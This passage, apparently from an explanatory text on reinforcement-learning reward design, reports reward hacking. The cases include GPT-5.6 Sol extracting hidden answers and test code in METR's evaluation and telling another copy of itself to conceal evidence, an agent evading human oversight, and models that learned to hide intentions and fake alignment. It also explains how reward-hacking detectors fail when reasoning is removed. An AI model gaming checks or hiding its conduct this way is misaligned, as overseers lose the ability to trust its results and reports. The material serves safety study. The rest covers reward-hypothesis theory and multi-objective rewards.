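A limit on response length was probably the deciding factor. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. At that length, an answer that comes last is likely to be cut off, and any tokens spent on it could have gone to more jargon. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or simply ran out of tokens, and that a test with a higher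 limit would settle it. They used one model, one random seed and one set of weights. Either way, the reward caused the failure, because it favoured responses too long to fit and gave no credit for an answer.

### When the score depends on how cheating is counted

Exploitation can also make a test result hard to interpret after training. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

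METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

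| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

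Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three out of seven) if the tester excludes those attempts. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved some of those three tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Excluding the attempts removes the tasks on which the model chose to cheat, which may be the hardest ones. Excluding them for GPT-5.6 Sol left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

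METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It also warns that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. Any exploit that METR missed counts as an honest success in all three figures.

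### Patterns across cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, drawn from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are first-hand accounts that the researchers involved gave for the collection. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. In another, a system got round human oversight of a physical manipulation task.

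The collection divides the accounts into five overlapping groups. In the first, systems found better solutions than any human had. In the second, they met the literal terms of the reward without doing the task. In the third, they broke limits of their environment that the developers had thought unbreakable. The fourth covers large models trained on internet data, which have the same faults and sometimes worse ones. In the fifth, scientists use the systems' inventiveness to make discoveries, for example by running experiments that an AI proposed.

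Dharna and colleagues argue that discoveries and exploits come from the same process. Their best-known example of a discovery is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A search that ignores convention can find such a move, and it can also find a flaw in a reward. A strange move that wins at Go or chess is a good move, but a strange response that scores highly on a reward for citations and jargon needs a closer look.

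The collection can't be used to estimate how common exploitation is, because researchers pick memorable cases. But most of its cases arose during ordinary research rather than in tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so they are better evidence that exploitation happens without anyone looking for it.

More worryingly, learning to exploit a metric may lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In late 2025 Anthropic reported on models that learned to exploit coding tests in training environments like those it uses for its own products. The models also began to misbehave in ways the tests had not rewarded. The researchers had given the models information about the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided. In a review of this work, Wang and colleagues say that the wider misbehaviour can include hiding intentions and pretending to share the developers' aims,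 and that it can survive later safety training. They suggest that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as separate from doing the task, and then looks for ways to satisfy the evaluator wherever that is easier. If this hypothesis is right, an exploit that looks harmless in one task is a reason to check the model's conduct in others.

### Signs to watch for during training

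The clearest sign is a gap between the training score and an independent measure of what the designers want. In the legal study, this gap appeared early in the 476 training steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. A developer checking accuracy every few steps could have stopped training at step 45.

The independent measure can also miss important changes in behaviour. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The model had gone from guessing to mostly not answering, but the two behaviours get similar scores, and the average stayed near zero throughout training. A designer should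 therefore test the independent measure with the same small changes that exposed the weaknesses of the diversity indices, and also with a system that does nothing.

Falling variety is another sign. *RebuttalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to answer the reviewers of scientific papers, found that without a diversity term the model wrote repetitive, templated responses that still scored well on parts of the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the repetition score of a small model's stories rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on a model's own verdicts on the stories. That training also left odd strings of characters in some stories. The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs, lowered the repetition score to 7.52.

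Some loss of variety is harmless, such as when a question has only one right answer. Exploitation can also increase variety, as it did when a model answered mathematics problems in another language. A sharp change in either direction is a reason to read the outputs, which takes little time and catches a lot of exploitation. For example, reading ten responses from Chen and colleagues' mathematics model would have been enough to notice the dog.

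Developers should also record each component of the reward separately, because the total does not show which one produced the gain. In the legal study, citations carried more than three times the weight of length, yet length rose by 1.84 standard deviations and citations by only 0.56. Length was the easiest feature to raise, because the model only had to keep writing. When most of the gain comes from the component that takes the least skill, the model has probably found a shortcut. In the worst case, the easy component adds enough reward to make up for a wrong answer.

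### What detectors catch and miss

Developers of large systems can't read every output, so they use automatic detectors. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) evaluated some of these detectors on transcripts of AI agents working on computer tasks. Some agents had exploited the tests, and others had solved the tasks honestly or failed.

Belenky and colleagues trained a small model on a laptop to separate transcripts containing exploits from honest ones. It caught 83% of the exploits while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest transcripts. A large language model acting as judge caught 71% on the same test at the same false-alarm rate, and the researchers estimate that the judge costs about 10,000 times as much per transcript.

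A 5% false alarm rate can be a burden when exploits are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are exploits, the small detector will flag about 83 of them and about 495 of the others, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. People would have to check the flagged runs, but that is far less work than checking all 10,000.

A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning and left only their commands and the computer's replies. The small detector's success rate fell from 83% to 9%. A new version, trained from the start on transcripts without reasoning, caught 23%. It found exploits in which the agent had searched for the files that check its work, but missed those in which the agent had only browsed files, as an honest programmer would. In the data set's original tests, large language models caught 62% of exploits when they could read the reasoning and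 44% when they could not.

These detectors may therefore work mainly because agents write down what they are doing. Belenky and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to avoid detection could delete or alter this text. Their data may also make the detectors look better than they are, because researchers had instructed the agents to exploit the tests, and an agent following such an instruction may describe its exploit more openly than one that found it on its own. The team tried to correct for this by removing the transcripts that still mentioned the instruction, about a third of the transcripts with exploits.

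Checks on the output can be just as shallow. Sahoo and Shenk built an automatic test of whether a legal citation looks plausible, and all 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses passed. One of them, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and only a search of a case database could show whether it exists. They also designed a score to detect responses that look expert without being correct. But the score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward already encouraged, so nearly every response scored close to the maximum after training. They conclude that a detector must not share features with the reward it monitors.

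GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI shared records of internal incidents in which the model also hid misbehaviour, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring caught these incidents, since this suggests the monitoring would also catch something worse. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

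METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A test before release can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that cheats undetected. METR says that finding out which is the case would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

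## Whether any single reward number could be enough

Detecting exploits would matter less if designers could put everything they want into the reward, because raising the reward would then be the same as doing the task. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal, implies that such a reward always exists. It claims that one number at each step can express the goal, that the numbers for different steps can be added up (often with later ones counting for less), and that a risky plan is worth the average of its possible totals. Most of the formal objections concern the adding and the averaging.

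### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) later extended the idea from goals to intelligence.

- Intelligence consists of abilities such as perception, language, social intelligence and imitation. Researchers often give each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word.
- In a rich environment, an agent needs many of these abilities to earn as much as possible of even a simple reward.
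- An agent that learns well by trial and error could therefore acquire the abilities without anyone asking for them.
- Powerful reinforcement learning could then lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a person.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation. The paper accepts that an agent may have several objectives, but argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. It treats methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

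TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless", arguing that the paper repeats it without specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because the pebble story describes what an agent might need and nobody has trained such an agent. The story is still a plausible account of how one simple goal could require many skills.

### Replies about capability and about safety

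In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make two independent objections: a single reward number can't account for all of intelligence, and relying on one would be a dangerous way to build AGI.

On capability, they accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it could account for abilities that involve conflicting aims, such as persuading a listener without losing their trust. One reason is that a weighted sum of objectives can rule out a compromise even if it is what the designer wants. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so the third is never picked. Another reason is that an agent that sees only the combined reward has to learn again when priorities change, whereas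 one that sees each objective separately can prepare for several sets of priorities in advance.

Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker. Animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and how much a brain values food depends on how hungry the animal is. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also think the reward hypothesis fails for living things, but they point out that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and hunger can be part of the state. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an AI system might develop many internal rewards by itself, as animals did through evolution, which they describe as optimising reproduction alone. They reply that designing several objectives from the start is more practical. That is a good engineering argument,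 but it doesn't show that one reward is insufficient.

Their safety argument doesn't depend on any of this. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. If Silver and colleagues are right about capability, the danger is greater, because the pebble reward would produce a very capable agent whose only goal is to collect pebbles. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the paper, therefore argues that even if a single reward were enough for general intelligence, it would not be enough for AGI that serves human interests.

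Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley develop the safety case for alignment researchers in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They would give the agent a separate reward for each concern and a function that combines them. The agent still ends up with one number, but because it calculates that number itself, it can report the trade-offs it made, such as accepting a few seconds' delay to halve the risk of a collision. In their work on avoiding side effects, tuning the agent to find a safe policy took much longer on some problems when it had a single reward. They acknowledge that their approach needs more computation and that less than 1% of reinforcement learning research has studied it.

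Separate rewards don't help with a concern that nobody lists. The function that combines them can also be bad, as the reserve board found when it added the Simpson index to the number of birds.

### When a suitable reward exists

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for that to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which record everything the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover lotteries, which pick one of several histories at fixed odds. Four of the conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, published in the 1940s.

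- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than a lottery between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

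When all four hold, we can give every history a number, called its utility, so that average utility ranks all the lotteries correctly. The reward for a step is then how much that step changes the utility. This is already a single reward for the whole goal, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action. Such a reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If we add the same first step to two histories, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. When the factor is 1, adding the step leaves the strength of the preference unchanged. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward for the goal exists exactly when all five axioms hold.

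People may reasonably reject completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. Abel and colleagues note in their paper on the dogmas of the field that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that goals can involve incomparable values. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who compares two car journeys, one faster and one safer, and answers that neither is better. Developers who train systems on human comparisons commonly discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues use them to learn a separate reward for each objective. Their method requires someone to specify the number of objectives in advance, makes the fitting problem non-convex and therefore harder to solve, and usually leaves no single best policy.

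### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. One example is a task in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

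A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot visits two meadows in turn and must mow exactly one of them. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for mowing each meadow, and l₁ and l₂ the rewards for leaving it. The acceptable plans earn m₁ + l₂ and l₁ + m₂, while mowing both earns m₁ + m₂ and mowing neither earns l₁ + l₂. The acceptable totals have the same sum as the unacceptable ones, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than the other two. The goal violates the fifth axiom because whether the robot should mow the second meadow depends on what it did at the first.

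To see how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small worlds, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every type of world, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The team also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

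Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. This test is stricter than requiring only that the reward make one chosen policy the best. A reward that passes the weaker test always exists if the chosen policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Most goals of three types fail the stricter test.

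A single reward can express a goal with several objectives only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. It therefore cannot express the max-min rule that CAPTAIN's developers proposed for consulting local people, except in special cases such as when one group is always the worst served. It also cannot express a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets.

A single reward number also fails to capture goals that involve caution about risk. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a utility across all possible paths, as long as each step counts at least half as much as the one before, which it nearly always does in practice.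 A designer can find a reward that works in some simple environments, but it will fail in others.

The remaining type concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, and having to make the list defeats much of the purpose of a system that learns in unfamiliar places.

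These results concern exact agreement. They don't show how much a designer would lose by using the best approximate reward, a question Skalse and Abate leave for further work.

### Gathering food within a risk budget

Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit it can survive. Researchers call this a constrained problem, because it maximises one total while limiting another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that presented such problems as a challenge to Sutton, suggests that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives.

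Suppose a bird can spend each day in the open, where it finds 10 grams of seed and takes 2 points of risk, or in a hedge, where it finds 4 grams and takes none. Its average risk must not exceed 1 point a day. If it goes out with probability p, it gathers 4 + 6p grams and takes 2p points of risk on average. The risk limit means p can be at most ½, so the best policy is to go out with probability ½, which gathers 7 grams a day on average. Of the two policies that don't randomise, staying in the hedge every day yields only 4 grams, and going out every day exceeds the risk limit.

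Suppose a designer replaces the budget with a single reward, worth a for a day in the open and b for a day in the hedge. The bird's average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Plotted against p, this is a straight line, so it is highest at one end or the same everywhere. If the reward is grams of food minus a penalty for each point of risk, the bird therefore does best by always feeding in the open, does best by always feeding in the hedge, or does equally well with any mix of the two.

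| Penalty per point of risk | What maximises the reward |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Going out every day, which breaks the budget |
| Exactly 3 | Every policy, including going out every day |
| Above 3 | Staying in the hedge every day |

No penalty makes half-and-half the only best policy. The same is true of larger problems with a finite number of situations and actions. In any situation, a policy that randomises earns the average of what its possible actions would earn, which is never more than the best of them would earn. Choosing the best action in each situation therefore gives a deterministic policy that earns at least as much, so some deterministic policy is always among the best.

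Despite its title, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that a class of goals, including constrained ones, cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action and stays the same over time.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show which axioms fail. Under the budget, staying in the hedge is better than going out every day. Mixing each policy equally with staying in the hedge reverses the order, because the mix that includes going out yields 7 grams at an acceptable risk, while staying in yields 4. This violates independence. Continuity also fails. Going out half the time is better than staying in the hedge, which is better than going out every day. But any lottery between going out half the time and going out every day exceeds the budget, however small the chance of going out every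 day, so no such lottery is exactly as good as staying in the hedge.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that the goal is at fault, since tossing a coin to decide whether to go out doesn't make a day in the open any less dangerous. That is a good objection if the bird chooses only once, but it is much weaker if the limit applies to an average over many days or many birds, because going out half the time is then an obvious way to comply.

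### What the repairs cost

One fix is to give the agent a memory. If the bird's state includes what it did yesterday, it can go out every other day and meet the budget without randomising. A reward of 10 for going out after a day in the hedge, 4 for staying in and −20 for going out two days running would teach it to do this. But the designer had to work out that the bird should alternate days before writing the reward. If hawks arrived and raised the risk of a day in the open to 4 points, alternating would still earn the most reward, and the bird would take twice the risk its budget allows.

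Adding memory solves the problem when only the fifth axiom fails. The mowing robot only needs to remember whether it mowed the first meadow. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and dislikes variation in its total. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this if the state includes the earlier reward. Memory can't restore independence or continuity, because even a reward based on the full history requires them.

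A full history also becomes unmanageable. If 10 different things can happen each day, there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 days, and an agent would almost never meet the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory might not be able to compute a reward that depends on the full history.

The other fix is to keep a running total for each objective and apply a nonlinear function to the totals, such as "total food if total risk is within the budget, otherwise nothing". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that this method can produce and Markov rewards cannot. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe two drawbacks of turning the result back into a single reward. The agent receives no reward until the end, which slows learning, and its state must include the running totals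 because the best action can depend on them.

The designer also has to decide whether the function applies to each run or to the average over runs. Suppose the bird chooses only once, by tossing a coin. Its average risk of 1 point is within the budget, but in half of the runs it takes 2 points and exceeds the budget. An agent that receives a ready-made number can only optimise the version that applies to each run. Optimising a function of the averages takes a different training method, such as the general one that Skalse and Abate outline for smooth functions.

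With this repair, the function still gives each policy one score, but that score no longer has to be an expected sum of rewards. Designers can go further and replace scores with formal rules about what must happen over time, but this loses information. In a deterministic environment, such a rule can only sort deterministic policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't give three of them three different ranks.

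### Representing a goal, writing it down and optimising it safely

People who argue about the reward hypothesis often confuse the questions of whether some number represents a goal, whether anyone can write that number down, and whether it stays safe when a strong optimiser pursues it.

A single number can usually represent the goal, since anyone who can rank a finite list of plans can number them from worst to best. This can fail when the set of options is infinite. For example, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues note that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which any gain on one objective, however small, outweighs every possible gain on another. The theorems about Markov rewards mostly concern whether the number can take a form that standard training can use.

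Writing down a suitable reward is much harder than proving that one exists. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues observe that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward for survival doesn't help anyone build a reward that makes a machine behave like a squirrel. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms, but someone has to supply those preferences. For a self-driving taxi, they would include exactly how much extra risk of a crash a slightly faster journey is worth. Psychologists have found that people's choices break the axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour differs from their goals. That defends the theorem, but a developer who learns a reward from people's choices has only those choices to work with. Skalse and Abate add that most such methods assume a Markov reward exists, so they fit a wrong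 one when none does.

Even if a single number can represent the true objective, strongly optimising a reward can be unsafe when the designer has written the wrong one. In the four-group reserve, one short formula represented the true objective exactly, but the planner's reward covered only the birds, so the planner ruined the amphibians and butterflies.

A reward can also fail to represent a goal and still be safe. With a penalty of 4 for each point of risk, the bird would stay in the hedge every day, however hard it pursued the reward. It would gather 3 grams a day less than it would under the best policy, and it would never exceed its budget.

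## Writing an objective with several parts

The foraging bird needed a limit on risk as well as a reward for food, and most goals that people care about also have several parts. A designer has to decide which objectives to include, how to combine them, which ones must not be sacrificed for gains in others, and who makes the remaining decisions. *Scalarisation* means combining several objectives into one number with a formula, most commonly a weighted sum.

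### Which parts to list

The small changes that exposed the gaps in diversity indices also help here. If a change would upset people and no listed part registers it, the list is too short. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests asking of each part what the system could get away with if that part were missing. The book describes training a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward had five parts:

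- correctness, measured by how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1
- grounding, or how far the words of the answer appear in the text the model had retrieved
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands.

Verma then tried to show that each part was necessary. With correctness alone as the objective, the model made far more searches than the questions needed, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. The evidence for individual parts is weaker because the run without grounding ran out of memory and stopped early, Verma paused the run without the search penalty, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started.

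A failure doesn't always call for adding another part to the objective. Verma found that the model did badly on questions that needed several searches because a limit on the number of turns was cutting it off. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points, with no change to the reward. Checking such limits first is worthwhile because every extra part gives the model another way to raise its total reward.

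### What a weighted sum cannot choose

The three plans described earlier, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, all lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Many people would choose the (4, 4) plan.

No weighted sum selects the middle plan, because on a graph that plan lies below the straight line joining the extremes, and a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. If the middle plan scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any two weights between 0.4 and 0.6 that add up to 1 would select it. A designer who keeps adjusting weights and only gets extreme plans may therefore be looking for a plan that no weights can select.

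Requiring a score of at least 3 on each objective selects the middle plan, because the other two plans don't meet that minimum. A max-min rule, which picks the plan whose worst score is highest, also selects it.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that a high score on one objective can hide a severe violation of another in a weighted sum. They give the example of a security expert who asks a chatbot for code to analyse a vulnerability. A single score that mixes helpfulness and safety tends to produce either a refusal or unsafe compliance, and the score doesn't show which value the chatbot sacrificed.

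### Alternating between the extremes

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the middle plan is unnecessary, because alternating between the two extreme plans gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives.

A 1956 theorem about averages supports this reply. Paxton (2026) explains it in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. The theorem concerns games in which each round pays out a list of numbers, and it states exactly when a player can steer the average payoff towards a target region, such as "at least 5 on both objectives", whatever the opponent does. The gap between the average and the region shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

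In Blackwell's game, however, each round's payoff depends only on what the players do in that round, whereas a reserve's payoff also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose high water gives frogs a score of 10 and ground-nesting birds 0, low water does the reverse, and a middling level gives both 4. Suppose also that a score of 0 means the group has died out and will not return. If the manager starts with high water, the birds are gone after the first year. Low water in the second year then kills the frogs without bringing back the birds. Over ten years the averages are 1 for frogs and 0 for birds, compared with 4 for each if the water stays at the middling level.

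Tossing a coin once and keeping the result doesn't help either. The expected score is (5, 5), but whichever way the coin lands, the reserve loses one of the groups. Two separate reserves, one wet and one dry, would achieve the average and keep both groups, so specialising works well when the losing group can live somewhere else, but the last population of a species can't. A designer should therefore check whether each objective can recover from zero, and protect those that can't at every moment, not just on average.

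### When the easy part takes over

A weighted sum can also stop a model from learning when some parts are much easier to improve than others. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in a training method where a language model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward covers both correct formatting and correct reasoning. Formatting is easier, so the model soon formats every answer properly. If all the answers are still wrong, they all earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and the model has nothing to learn from.

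This is an argument about the mechanism, and their own trial of a format reward had a different result. They gave small models a reward of 0 for a badly formatted answer, 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong one and 1 for a correct one. After 300 steps the average reward was still below 0.1, so the models had not reliably learned even the formatting.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training on several objectives can worsen performance on one of them. Lu and Jiang trained language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. One model answered 53.5% of problems correctly after training on accuracy alone. When the same model was trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives, its accuracy reached about 50% and then fell to 35.9%, while its answers became shorter and clearer.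 Accuracy also fell from its peak when the model was trained on accuracy alone, but by less than half as much.

Their explanation is that a small training step makes a model's higher-scoring answers more common. An objective therefore improves if answers with a higher total score also tend to be better on that objective, and declines if they tend to be worse. In technical terms, the direction depends on the sign of the covariance between the objective and the total across the answers the model currently gives.

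Suppose a model is trained to maximise the sum of its scores for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and it gives two kinds of answer. A worked solution scores 1, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.5. A short wrong guess scores 0, 1 and 1, a total of 2. With a step size of 1, each training step multiplies the odds of a guess by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a fifth of the answers are guesses at the start, three quarters are guesses after five steps. The average total has then risen from 1.6 to about 1.88, while accuracy has fallen from 80% to 25%.

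This explains only some of what Lu and Jiang saw. On the mathematics problems, the covariance between accuracy and the total was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. They point out that the rule describes one step at a time and can't predict where training ends up. The type of model also mattered a great deal. They tested ten methods of combining the objectives on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, 18 of them on two closely related models. Accuracy was the objective that suffered in every case.

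The effect was worst in news summarisation. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness score rose, because a summary that states almost nothing contains few errors.

### A reward that stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell

Verma's search model shows the same failure in a single training run. The reward was the weighted sum of the five parts. At step 500 training seemed to be going well, and the model answered about 26.8% of questions it had not trained on exactly right. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, the grounding measure was about 88%, and the model made roughly one search per question. It appeared careful and economical on these measures, but its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen to about 19.9%.

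Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers running on until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected that the limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the problem was the form of the reward. In a weighted sum, a wrong answer still earns the points for good behaviour, and those points are easier to get than the points for being right.

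The repair was to make the behaviour count only when the answer is right. If f is the correctness score and b is the weighted total of the other four parts, the new reward is

f + f × σ(f) × b,

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The multiplier f × σ(f) acts as a gate. It is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an answer with a correctness of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma preferred a smooth gate to a simple pass or fail so that nearly correct answers would still get some credit for good behaviour.

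To see why this helps, suppose one style of working gets 27 out of 100 answers right and earns 0.3 for behaviour, while another gets 20 right and earns 0.4.

| Reward | 27% correct, behaviour 0.3 | 20% correct, behaviour 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gated | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The sum favours the less accurate style, while the gate favours the more accurate one. Halving the weight on behaviour would also put the more accurate style ahead, 0.42 to 0.40, so Verma's claim that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere is too strong. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal drops too low. At its strongest setting, it increased the weight on accuracy to 74% of the total and raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, with some loss of conciseness. Training on accuracy alone reached a higher accuracy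 of 53.5%.

If a model gets almost everything wrong, the gate turns off the behaviour parts almost every time and the model learns almost nothing from them, so Verma recommends some earlier training or partial credit first. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a model that is likely to fail can make twenty pointless searches without lowering its reward. Nor does the gate stop a model from earning extra reward by adding something useless to a correct answer. One model did this by adding an unrelated problem after a correct piece of arithmetic.

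Verma's account is better evidence of the failure than of how much the fix helped. The project at first measured accuracy on about 36 questions per data set, where chance can move a score near 50% by 16 points either way. If the two averages came from tests of that size, part of the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% could be noise. Two later evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. In another comparison, a run with the plain weighted sum did worse than the gated one but did not collapse. So the gate seems to improve training, but it may not determine whether training collapses.

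### Floors, priority orders and the worst part

Other rules protect some or all of the objectives directly. The table applies several of them to the three plans.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | Either extreme |
| Floor of 3 on each objective | Fails | Passes | Fails | (4, 4) |
| Strict priority to the first objective | 10 | 4 | 0 | (10, 0) |
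| First objective at least 3, then the most of the second | 0 | 4 | Fails | (4, 4) |
| Max-min | 0 | 4 | 0 | (4, 4) |
| Soft max-min, k = 1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | (4, 4) |

A designer can maximise one objective while setting floors, or minimum levels, for others. CAPTAIN's target for Madagascar's trees included a floor for each species.

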